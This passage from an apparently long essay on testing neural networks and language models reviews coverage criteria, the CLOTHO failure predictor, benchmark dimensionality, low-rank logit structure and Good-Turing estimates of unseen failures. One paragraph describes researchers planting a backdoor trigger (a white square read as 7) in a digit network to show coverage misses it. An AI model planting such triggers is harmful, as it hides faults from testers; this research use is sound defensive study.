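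Surprise coverage did better. Its likelihood version had a moderate or stronger correlation on five of the nine combinations, including 0.91 or more on a digit-reading network. But the tester must choose an upper limit for surprise, above which inputs count as irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues lowered that limit, the correlation on the digit network fell from 0.91 to 0.08 for one attack and turned negative for the other three. They found no guidance on how to set the limit.

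Harel-Canada and colleagues studied the effect of pursuing neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). As Yang and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers added a reward for raising neuron coverage to a standard method for generating adversarial examples, and the method became worse at generating them. Pursuing coverage can therefore get in the way of finding as many failures as possible.

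In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether coverage is related to robustness, meaning how well a network resists small changes to its input. They trained 25 image-recognition networks and retrained each on adversarial examples from three kinds of attack, which gave 100 networks in all. The correlation between neuron coverage and CLEVER, a score that estimates how large a change is needed to fool a network, was between −0.16 and −0.29. Because they measured coverage with the same test suite on every network, this result provides little evidence about whether one suite is better than another. In a second analysis, more relevant to testers, they compared the extra coverage that adversarial examples added with the extra robustness a network gained from retraining on them, and found no positive correlation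 for any coverage criterion.

Yang and colleagues checked this more directly in 2022, while replicating an earlier critical study on more networks and datasets. They used the tool DeepHunter to alter images and divided the failures it found into those that raised coverage and those that didn't. Networks retrained on the first group were not significantly better on any of 11 quality measures than networks retrained on the second. The smallest p-value was 0.079, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Attacks that follow the network's gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the error, caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter's coverage-driven search did.

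One result in the same study favours coverage-driven tools. Retraining on the failures found by either DeepHunter or gradient attacks did not fix those found by the other. This held even when Yang and colleagues stopped DeepHunter from rotating or blurring images, which gradient attacks can't do. Using both methods could therefore help testers find different kinds of failure, even though one method finds fewer failures overall. It is less clear that coverage guidance explains this result, since DeepHunter's random alterations might find the same failures without it.

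### Results for language models

Nearly all of this work was on images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested the criteria on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They used six open models, from ALBERT (12 million parameters) to LLaMA (7 billion), and six tasks: translation, summarisation and four classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic or judging the sentiment of film reviews. The criteria were neuron coverage, k-multisection, boundary and strong-activation coverage, NLC, NLC+ and a causal criterion, which measures how many of the network's connections can be recovered from its activations on the tests.

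They first tested whether coverage responds to errors or just to new inputs. Starting from 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, they made one set of altered texts that the model still classified correctly and another that it misclassified. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question left the model's answer the same, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it. Both sets raised coverage. In LLaMA-type models, strong-activation coverage rose by 21.8 percentage points with the harmless alterations and by 22.6 with those that caused errors.

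The abstract reports that the erroneous texts added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones, averaged over all criteria and models. The discussion of the results gives 0.28%, and averaging the changes in the published table gives about 0.23 percentage points. On any of these figures, almost all the extra coverage comes from the inputs being new rather than wrong. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does seem to respond to errors, but far too weakly to help find them.

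Coverage was much better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with sets in which most texts were slightly altered copies of a few originals. A good criterion should give the originals the highest score, even against a larger set of near-copies. The criteria ranked the sets correctly in 26 of 33 configurations (11 settings of the criteria on each of three models). Adding the results for translation and summarisation brings the total to 44 of 55 (the paper gives 56). Boundary, strong-activation and causal coverage were right every time, and NLC and NLC+ caused many of the mistakes.

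A second test of diversity compared coverage for 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split equally between two. Coverage should rise in that order, and it did in 30 of 33 configurations. A developer could use coverage to check whether a suite built from templates contains a thousand rewordings of a few dozen ideas.

In the last experiment, coverage guided the search for failures. Ren and colleagues made 10,000 variants of 1,000 texts by substituting synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided searches kept variants that raised coverage and altered them again.

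| Guidance for the search | Adversarial examples among 10,000 variants |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Combining all three criteria added 4.56 percentage points, as the abstract says. The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, which doesn't match the results. Neuron coverage alone added 15 examples, which could easily be due to chance.

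The search guided by the combined criteria found 29% more adversarial examples than the unguided search. An unguided search would find as many by making about 12,900 variants instead of 10,000, so guidance saves time only if measuring coverage takes less time than making and running the extra 2,900. The combined search took about four and a half minutes on classification tasks and more than two hours on translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues give no time for the unguided search, so we can't tell from their results which search would find more adversarial examples in the same time.

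The researchers conclude that coverage is useful for assessing simple diversity but "largely a placebo" for revealing errors. That seems fair for the models they tested, but those models are small and old by current standards. The failures came from small changes to single texts, and the researchers did not test long conversations, tools or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. They also averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. If a neuron responded strongly to one word out of a hundred, its average would barely change, so the experiment could have missed some signals of error.

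### Predicting failures from internal states

A test raises coverage by the same amount whether the model passes or fails, which may explain why coverage is a poor guide to failures. *CLOTHO* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) kept the idea of surprise but measured it against inputs that the model had already handled correctly. Feldt and Yoo, who had helped to invent surprise adequacy, also worked on *CLOTHO*.

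CLOTHO works on one task at a time, such as correcting spelling or repairing broken data files. It runs an input through the model and records the activations at the last token of the prompt, in the layer about two thirds of the way through the network. It does this before the model writes anything, which saves the computation of generating an answer. CLOTHO then fits a Gaussian mixture, a combination of several bell-shaped clusters, to the activations from inputs that passed. The score for a new input is the negative logarithm of its density under this mixture, so inputs far from every cluster of passes get high scores.

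People have to label some inputs as passes or failures first. CLOTHO begins with about ten labelled examples and selects more for labelling in batches of ten. It takes half of each batch from places where the clusters overlap and half from places far from anything labelled so far. Yoon and colleagues stopped at 500 labels, on average 5.4% of the inputs for a task.

CLOTHO was tested on eight tasks with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Given one failing and one passing input, it scored the failing one higher 71.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 100 inputs it ranked highest, an average of 80.4 failed, compared with 73.1 for a simpler measure of surprise and about 39 for a random choice. The simpler measure, which assumes a single cluster, did better on some tasks, including topic classification.

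The method needs access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. Yoon and colleagues therefore used scores from the open models to choose tests for GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The 100 top-ranked tests contained 42.5 failures on average, against 18.7 for 100 chosen at random. Evidently, inputs that are hard for one model are often hard for others. There were exceptions, such as the task of repairing data files, where the top 500 tests by Mistral's scores contained 7.9 failures for GPT-4o mini, against 14.9 for a random choice.

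This is much stronger evidence that a method finds failures than any coverage criterion has produced, and a developer with a large pool of unlabelled inputs could save a lot of work with CLOTHO. But it ranks inputs only by how likely they are to fail, so all 42 failures in a top 100 could have the same cause. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing unusual inputs near different clusters, which they had not yet tried. The experiments also used tasks with clear right answers and high failure rates, from 12% to 92% of inputs, so they don't show whether the method would find a failure that happens once in a million conversations, or one that depends on the ninth message of a long exchange.

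### What a coverage percentage leaves out

Coverage might be more useful if it counted the features found by sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to know what to do about one that no test has activated. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable subjects, so a developer who counted them could discover, for example, that no test of the refund agent had involved a legal threat, and then add one that did. However, the list of features depends on how the autoencoder was trained, and a new kind of failure may be an unusual combination of familiar features. Feature coverage would also have to respond much more to errors than to harmless changes,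 which neuron coverage did not do in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

Activation coverage measures novelty reasonably well, meaning how much internal activity a suite produces that earlier tests did not. This helps testers remove near-duplicates and notice neglected categories. Coverage doesn't show what share of a model's failures a suite has found, because it is a percentage of neurons or sections, and nobody knows how many failures there are. A suite that scores 90% may have found nearly all of the failures or almost none.

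Usman and colleagues came close to testing this by planting a fault. They added a small white square to 600 of the 60,000 images used to train a digit-reading network, so that it learned to read any digit with the square as a 7. On 1,000 ordinary test images, the network was 98.5% accurate and neuron coverage at a threshold of zero was 100%, even though none of the images had the square and so could not have revealed the fault. Boundary and strong-activation coverage rose when the researchers added images with the square, but a tester who didn't know about the square would have had no reason to add them.

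## How many dimensions model behaviour appears to have

Another way to judge how many tests a suite needs is to estimate the effective dimensionality of its scores, which is the number of independent directions in which models' scores vary. Researchers' estimates are usually below ten, even for suites with thousands of tasks.

### The participation ratio

Take a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and compute the correlation between every pair of columns. Suppose there are three benchmarks and each pair correlates at 0.9:

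| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the amounts of variation along its independent directions. In one direction all three scores rise together, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8. In the other two, some scores rise while others fall, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The participation ratio turns these amounts into an effective number of dimensions:

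(sum of eigenvalues)^2 / (sum of squared eigenvalues) = 3^2 / (2.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2) = 9 / 7.86 ≈ 1.15.

The three benchmarks behave like slightly more than one independent benchmark. If they were unrelated, all the eigenvalues would be 1 and the ratio would be 3. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5, the ratio would be 2.

This formula gives very little weight to directions with small variance. For k benchmarks that all correlate at ρ, it simplifies to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ^2). A hundred benchmarks that correlate at 0.5 therefore have about 3.9 effective dimensions, and the figure stays below 4 however many more such benchmarks the tester adds. Yet about half the variation in each score is unrelated to the other 99, so an effective dimensionality of 4 doesn't mean that four scores would predict the rest well.

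### Redundancy among benchmarks

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) computed the participation ratio for 22 benchmarks, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. They first subtracted each task's average pass rate so that the results would reflect differences between models rather than in task difficulty. The last column of the table shows roughly what participation ratio completely random results would give.

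| Benchmark | Tasks or scores | Models | Effective dimensions | If results were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (using software tools) | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 | 98 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (a mix of six benchmarks) | 6 | 4,576 | 1.7 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 500 | 134 | 7.9 | 106 |
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 1,140 | 153 | 28.9 | 135 |

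Two of the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard are nearly interchangeable. BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, correlates at 0.96 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. Removing MMLU-Pro lowers the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changes it by 0.30.

Topic labels are a poor predictor of which tests are redundant. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, but its subject scores have only 1.1 effective dimensions. On BigCodeBench, 100 tasks that all used one software library had about 18 effective dimensions, and 100 tasks spread over seven libraries had about 19. When Sha and Zhao instead chose the 100 tasks with the most similar patterns of passes and failures, the figure fell to about 10. Spreading a test suite evenly over topics may therefore add very few new dimensions.

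The figure of 29 for BigCodeBench is too high because it includes variation due to chance. Sha and Zhao shuffled the results 100 times, and only eight directions had more variation than shuffled data would normally produce. They estimated that eight or nine dimensions were statistically significant. When they randomly split the models into halves and compared the directions, only two or three were reliably the same in both.

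Other researchers have found one dominant direction in quite different collections of tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single direction accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores among frontier models. That share alone caps the participation ratio at 1/0.794^2, or about 1.6. The share is 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

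### Why the figure depends on the models compared

Scores on different tests correlate strongly across pools of language models because large recent models beat small old ones at almost everything. Similarly, if a school gave six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds the same tests of reading, arithmetic and drawing, the scores would correlate strongly because the older children would do better on all three. Among the sixteen-year-olds alone, the good readers and the good artists would often be different people.

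Effective dimensionality also depends on the number of models. For BigCodeBench, cutting the pool from 153 models to 10 reduces it from 29 to 7, and ten models can differ in at most nine independent directions.

Even the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks can depend on which models are included. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, mathematics scores correlate at about +0.5 with scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. In a selection of 188 better-known models, the correlation is −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size. But after they adjusted for size, the correlation was still +0.32 in the full pool and −0.63 in the selection, so how the models were selected or trained probably matters too.

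Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, compared whole leaderboards with their leading halves:

| Leaderboard | Scores | All models | Leading half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1.88 (458 models) | 2.86 (229 models) |
| Extended Open LLM suite | 12 | 2.11 (295 models) | 4.80 (148 models) |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 (37 models) | 4.74 (19 models) |

Keeping only the leading half of the models removes much of the difference in overall ability, which weakens the correlations and raises the estimated number of dimensions. Some of the increase is noise. Random scores for 19 models on seven tasks would give about 5.25, more than LiveBench's 4.74. Wang found no direction in the LiveBench data that exceeded chance, but found two in the leading half of the 12-score suite.

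Wang also analysed 31 benchmarks, from coding and mathematics to writing and images. Their effective dimensionality was 7.12 for 49 models and 5.71 for the strongest 25. However, most models lacked some scores, and Wang filled the gaps with averages, which tends to weaken correlations and so raise the figure. Without this step, only 32 models and four benchmarks would have remained. Wang calls the estimate indicative.

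### What scores leave undetermined

Wang also derived a limit on how much a set of scores can reveal about the models behind them. The derivation represents a model's capabilities as a solid shape in d dimensions, and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. Two shapes can have the same width in every measured direction and still differ in between, so two models with identical scores may have different capabilities. Along the directions that the benchmarks cover, the largest remaining difference is at most

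ε + C × R × m^(−1/(d − 1)),

where m is the number of benchmarks, R is the radius of a ball that contains both shapes, ε is the measurement error, and C depends on d and grows very slowly with m. The exponent contains d − 1 because the possible directions form the surface of a ball, which has one dimension fewer than the ball. This is the same curse of dimensionality that affects the covering radius, with benchmarks in place of test cases.

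Halving the main term in d dimensions takes 2^(d − 1) times as many benchmarks. That is twice as many in two dimensions, 16 times as many in five and about 70 times as many in 7.12. If capabilities change smoothly, without sharp thresholds, halving it in five dimensions would take only four times as many.

The formula is more useful for this rate of improvement than for the sizes it gives. For the leading half of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Wang calculates a possible difference of up to 21.2 standardised units, 123 times the gap between the top two models. This limit rules nothing out, because the shapes lie in a ball of radius 5.05 and no two can be more than 10.1 units apart.

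A simpler experiment gives better evidence that rankings are fragile. Wang split the 12 benchmarks of the extended suite into two random sets of six, ranked the 148 leading models on each set, and repeated this 500 times. The two sets had different top models in 92% of the trials, compared with more than 99% expected if the rankings were unrelated. On average, the two top-five lists shared 2.17 models, compared with 0.17 expected by chance. Six benchmarks are evidently enough to find a group of strong models, but not to identify the best one.

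The bound rests on two main assumptions. One is that each benchmark score changes almost linearly with the underlying capabilities. Wang checked this by predicting each score from the five largest directions in the data, which explained 80% to 98% of its variation across all models. Among the leading half of models, the lowest value was 71%. The check is partly circular because Wang computed the directions from the same scores.

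The other assumption is that capability profiles are convex, meaning they have no dents. Real models' profiles may well have dents, since models sometimes solve a hard problem and fail a variant that looks easier. Wang argues that dropping this assumption could only increase the uncertainty, because a dented shape has the same measured width as that shape with the dent filled in. Wang also notes that the bound is about what benchmarks can distinguish and doesn't support claims about deployment.

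### Few degrees of freedom or narrow tests

These low figures have two possible explanations. Model behaviour may really have few degrees of freedom, in which case a small suite can reveal most of it, or it may vary in many ways while existing tests measure only a few of them. Either explanation would produce highly correlated columns in a table of scores, so a single table can't show which is right. A better check is to add tests of a new kind and see whether the old scores predict the new ones.

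Models' scores on different benchmarks sometimes appear to reflect one main dimension, general capability. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) covers 12 benchmarks of how well models understand the physical world. The main direction of variation in models' scores on these benchmarks correlates at 0.952 with general capability, as measured by separate tests such as document reading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model a single capability number and finds that it predicts benchmark scores well.

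Other new tests do reveal something extra. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also cites a 2025 analysis by Burnham, who found a second direction and named it "Claudiness", after the Claude models that tended to combine strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested the creativity of 83 models in six domains. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation, and it persisted after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning. So creativity also varies mostly in one direction that reasoning tests don't fully capture.

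Wang provides the strongest evidence that existing tests are narrow. The extended suite combines six older benchmarks with six newer ones, and each set has its own main direction. Models' positions on the two directions correlated at only 0.27, well below what we would expect if both measured the same general ability.

"Few degrees of freedom" therefore seems a fair description of how a wide range of models differ in overall ability, but it fits differences among the leading models poorly. It can also mislead someone who needs a particular ability. The Open LLM Leaderboard has only 1.7 effective dimensions, yet its top model ranked 441st out of 4,576 in mathematics.

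Sha and Zhao caution that two tests with very highly correlated scores may still measure separate capabilities that current models happen to gain together. Most developers train on similar mixtures of text, so knowledge of law and chemistry tends to improve at the same time. A model trained mainly on chemistry would break this pattern, and a suite that had dropped its law test as redundant would miss the model's weakness in law.

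Small suites work well for ranking models of a familiar kind. Sha and Zhao found that 8% of the tasks on the Berkeley leaderboard were enough to nearly reproduce its full ranking, although BigCodeBench required 56%. But most benchmarks in these analyses measure capability. Wang's 12-score suite contains no safety benchmarks, so a developer can't learn from its 4.80 dimensions how many independent ways a model can do harm.

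### Variation within one model

All these figures describe how models differ from each other, whereas the developer of the refund agent wants to know how one model's behaviour differs from one situation to another. Suppose three models handle billing questions and legal threats with these success rates:

| | Billing questions | Legal threats |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 40% |
| Model B | 80% | 50% |
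| Model C | 90% | 60% |

The two columns correlate perfectly, so the effective dimensionality is 1. A tester could drop the legal threats and still rank the models correctly, but would not learn that all three score 30 points lower on them. The analysis cannot detect a weakness that all the models share equally. If all three failed every legal threat, for example, that column would have no variation and would contribute nothing to the participation ratio.

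Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured this kind of unevenness with 36 models and 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped each benchmark's questions by how similar a model's predictions were, then calculated how evenly the model's accuracy was spread across the groups. In ARC-Easy, a test of school science, biology questions outweigh geography, physics and chemistry, so a good overall score can hide a weakness in any of those three. Removing near-duplicate questions changed accuracy significantly on the least even benchmarks and hardly at all on the most even ones. As models grew, accuracy became less uniform in the Qwen and Llama families but more uniform in Gemma and OLMo.

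Single models do have low-dimensional structure, but in a different quantity, their logits. A logit is the score a language model gives each token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one, and a higher logit means a higher probability. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) arranges these logits in a large matrix. Each row is a prompt, and each column pairs a possible continuation with a candidate next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the prompt and the continuation.

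A matrix has rank d if every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. The matrices of the five open models in the study, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, are close to low rank. With the directions in a matrix sorted from largest to smallest, the size of the i-th direction was roughly proportional to i^(−α), where α was 0.536 for OLMo-7b and also slightly above one half for most of the other matrices. Approximation error depends on the squared sizes, which have a finite sum if α is greater than one half. A fixed number of directions can then reach a given accuracy however many prompts the matrix contains. If α is below one half, the number of directions needed grows with the matrix. An untrained model had an α of 0.374, so the structure appears to come from training.

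Golowich and colleagues then used this structure to produce text. They wrote a target prompt as a weighted sum of other prompts, ran the model only on the other prompts, and combined the logits to choose each new token. The resulting 15-token continuations were closer to the model's real behaviour than those from several simpler methods. The method worked even when the other prompts were scrambled nonsense.

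If a model had an exact rank of 1,000, a tester could record its logits after 1,000 suitable prompts and calculate the logits for any other prompt as a weighted sum of those. That would give the probability of a harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce one. In practice, however, Golowich and colleagues had to run the model on the target prompt followed by many unrelated continuations to find the weights, so a tester would still have to think of the prompt and try it. Someone would also have to decide which answers count as harmful.

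The approximation also improves slowly as its rank increases. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that the average error for a model with a billion parameters fell in proportion to d^(−0.1), where d is the rank. Halving the error would therefore take about 1,000 times the rank (2^10 = 1,024).

Low rank doesn't guarantee that a small sample of outputs is enough. A model of rank 2 can follow a hidden rule in which the last bit of a text depends on whether a particular subset of the earlier bits contains an odd number of ones, with occasional random errors. For 100 bits there are about 10^30 possible subsets, and researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the right one from samples alone. Golowich and colleagues proved that an algorithm can learn low-rank models efficiently if it can choose prompts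 and see the logits. But for models that are only approximately low rank, the proof requires the approximation error to fall much faster as rank increases than it did in their measurements.

### Rare failures outside the main directions

The participation ratio is insensitive to rare failures because they contribute so little variation. A test that half the models fail has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one that 1% of them fail has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. Suppose 1,000 tests of the first kind all vary together, so that a single direction has an eigenvalue of 250 and the effective dimensionality is exactly 1. Now add a test for a dangerous failure that occurs in 1% of models and is unrelated to everything else. The effective dimensionality becomes

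(250 + 0.01)^2 / (250^2 + 0.01^2) ≈ 1.00008.

The new test measures something entirely independent, but anyone who used the participation ratio to decide which tests to keep would discard it. The example also assumes that the suite contains an input that triggers the failure, which is unlikely if the failure is very rare.

Low-rank approximations of logits have a similar weakness, because Golowich and colleagues judge how closely an approximation matches the model by its average error over typical text. They consider this more faithful to real models than a limit on the largest error. Suppose an approximation is perfect except on one prompt in a million, where it underestimates the logit of a normally unlikely token by 10. The average error is at most 0.00001. But on that prompt, the token may be about e^10, or 22,000, times as likely as the approximation predicts.

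Compact descriptions can also leave out which unlikely outputs are dangerous. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits for a single next token from highest to lowest and found that they closely follow

logit at rank r ≈ μ − α × log r,

with α between about 1.4 and 1.7 in trained models. Sorted random numbers from a bell curve fit a line of this form about as well, though with different slopes, so part of the regularity comes from the sorting. If a tester keeps the 500 highest logits and describes all the others with just μ and α, the resulting probabilities are very close to the real ones. But the two numbers describe only the ranked list and don't identify the tokens in it. With α = 1.5, the token at rank 600 is 1,000 times as likely as the one at rank 60,000, and the formula can't tell the tester which of them would begin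 the dangerous answer.

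## Estimating what testing has not yet found

A behaviour that appears once in 3,000 tests hardly affects the participation ratio, but it helps a developer judge what the suite missed. If many kinds of behaviour appeared exactly once, there are probably others, about as rare, that didn't appear at all. Statisticians can estimate the total probability of those unseen kinds.

### The Good-Turing estimate

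The method comes from wartime codebreaking. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, needed the probability of events that had never occurred. In testing, this quantity is called the missing mass, the probability that the next case drawn shows a kind of behaviour not yet seen.

Suppose the developer of the refund agent draws n real conversations at random and sorts them into kinds of behaviour, such as paying a valid refund, asking for a receipt or inventing a policy. If kind i has probability p_i, the chance of seeing it exactly once is

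n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n − 1).

Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once, and dividing by n gives

sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n − 1).

Each term is also the chance that kind i is absent from n − 1 conversations and then appears in the next one. The sum is therefore the expected missing mass after n − 1 conversations, which is practically the same as after n. Writing f1 for the number of kinds seen exactly once,

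missing mass ≈ f1/n.

If 45 kinds of behaviour each appear exactly once in 3,000 conversations, the next conversation has about a 1.5% chance of showing a new kind. Out of a million further conversations, about 15,000 would include a kind that the sample missed.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) mentions a more intuitive way to get the same number. For each of the 3,000 conversations, the developer checks whether any of the other 2,999 shows the same kind. For 45 of them, none does, so 1.5% of the conversations would have shown a new kind if they had come last. This method requires only a way to decide whether two conversations show the same kind, whereas a coverage percentage requires a list of kinds in advance.

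The count should include harmless kinds of behaviour too. If the developer counted only failures and all 3,000 tests passed, f1 would be zero and so would the estimate, although by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. When harmless kinds are included, the chance of a new kind of failure is at most the missing mass, because a new kind of failure is also a new kind of behaviour. This assumes that the judge would recognise it as new.

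### What another 3,000 tests would find

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find if he went back. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) recounts this and examines the Good-Toulmin estimator, the standard method for answering his question.

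Multiplying 1.5% by 3,000 would predict 45 new kinds, which is too many, because the chance of finding something new falls with each discovery. For a better prediction, let λ be the number of times a kind should appear in 3,000 tests. The chance that it is absent from the first 3,000 but appears in the next 3,000 is approximately

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ) × (λ − λ^2/2 + λ^3/6 − ...).

The terms on the right are the chances of seeing the kind exactly once, twice, three times and so on in the first 3,000 tests, with alternating signs. Adding up over all kinds gives

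new kinds ≈ f1 − f2 + f3 − f4 + ...,

where f2 is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. Suppose the 3,000 conversations contain 120 kinds: 45 seen once, 20 twice, 12 three times, 8 four times and 35 more often. If 18 of those 35 have odd counts and 17 have even counts, the prediction is 45 − 20 + 12 − 8 + 1 = 30 new kinds. Eriksson shows how to put an interval around it. For a second sample of the same size, the variance is about the number of kinds already seen plus the prediction, here 150, so the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 54.

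Longer forecasts are much harder. If the second sample is r times as large as the first, the k-th term is multiplied by r^k. With r = 2, a single kind seen 20 times would change the estimate by about a million. Other estimators avoid this problem, but without further assumptions the range of reliable forecasts grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. Eriksson's own estimator did well in simulations that used 1,000 samples to predict the next 5,000. Its 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time for words in *Hamlet* and for American surnames, but only 78% of the time for 5,000 equally likely kinds.

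To forecast further, statisticians usually assume that the probabilities of rare kinds follow a power law. The number of kinds then grows in proportion to n^α, and a simple estimate of α is the share of observed kinds seen only once, here 45/120 = 0.375. By this formula, 3 million conversations would show about 1,600 kinds. A different formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds that exist as

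kinds seen + f1^2/(2 × f2) = 120 + 45^2/40 ≈ 171.

The two results are consistent, because Chao1 gives only a lower limit. But the gap between them shows how little we can learn from the sample about the number of unseen kinds. A thousand extra kinds with tiny probabilities would hardly change the missing mass.

### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a tool generates huge numbers of inputs for a program, typically by randomly changing example files called seeds. Each input corresponds to an animal caught in a forest, and each path through the program to a species. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on a library that reads JPEG images. The figures for the first day were as follows.

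| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

New paths were about nine times as rare at the second reading, after 24 hours, as at the first. But the time since the last new path, which AFL displays, had fallen from 18 minutes to 31 seconds, so a tester who relied on it would have thought the fuzzer was making faster progress. No input had crashed the program. Since a new crash would count as a new path, the chance that the next input would find a new path was also an upper limit on the chance that it would find a crash.

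The estimated share of paths found is less trustworthy. It implies a total of about 6,400 paths at 12 hours and 5,200 at 24 hours, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. So after a day AFL had found at most about 95% of the paths, rather than the estimated 98%.

One test can also show several kinds of behaviour at once, which can inflate the estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program whose 100th test enters a rarely used branch and runs about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The number of pieces seen in only one test jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the ordinary formula divides this by 100 to give an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain something no other test contains. There are three, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, with purely random fuzzing,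 their method's typical error was about a fifth of the ordinary formula's. Anyone testing a chatbot should probably count this way too, since one long conversation can contain an invented policy, a rude reply and a wrong amount.

### The share of users who will meet an unknown defect

A fuzzer doesn't use software as people do, so estimates based on fuzzing don't directly measure the risk to users. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from people who try software before release. A defect on the sign-in screen then counts for much more than one in an obscure menu, because more people run into it. If 3,000 people each try the refund agent once and 45 defects affect exactly one person each, about 1.5% of later users should meet a defect that nobody has reported.

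The denominator has to include people who had no trouble. Every draw in the paper's simulation is an encounter with a defect, but most real users don't encounter one. If 100,000 people tried the agent and filed 3,000 reports, the chance that the next report describes a new defect would be 1.5%, while the share of users affected by a new defect would be nearer 45/100,000, or 0.045%. The data must also record every encounter with a defect. Bug trackers often merge repeated reports into a single entry, which makes common defects look rare.

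The estimate is an upper bound only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound. They simulated 20 equally common defects and compared the estimate with the true missing mass.

| Encounters sampled | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate was at least as high as the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
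| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 encounters, a developer who treated the estimate as a limit would have been too optimistic in 47% of samples. The improvement at 100 encounters comes mostly from samples that already contain all 20 defects, which leaves nothing to underestimate. A developer who wants a limit that holds 95% of the time has to add a margin. The usual large-sample formula for the standard error is

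sqrt(f1 × (1 − f1/n) + 2 × f2) / n,

which comes to 0.31 percentage points for the refund agent. Adding 1.645 standard errors raises the limit from 1.5% to about 2.0%.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also argue that the bound covers defects hidden behind other defects, because nobody can reach a hidden defect without first meeting the one blocking it. That is true only while the blocking defect remains. Suppose a login error stops 10% of users and many testers report it. The error does not add to the count of defects seen only once, but after the developer fixes it, all of those users could run into a second error on the next screen. The paper's claim applies only to software released in its current state, so testers need a new sample after every repair.

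### How finely to sort behaviours

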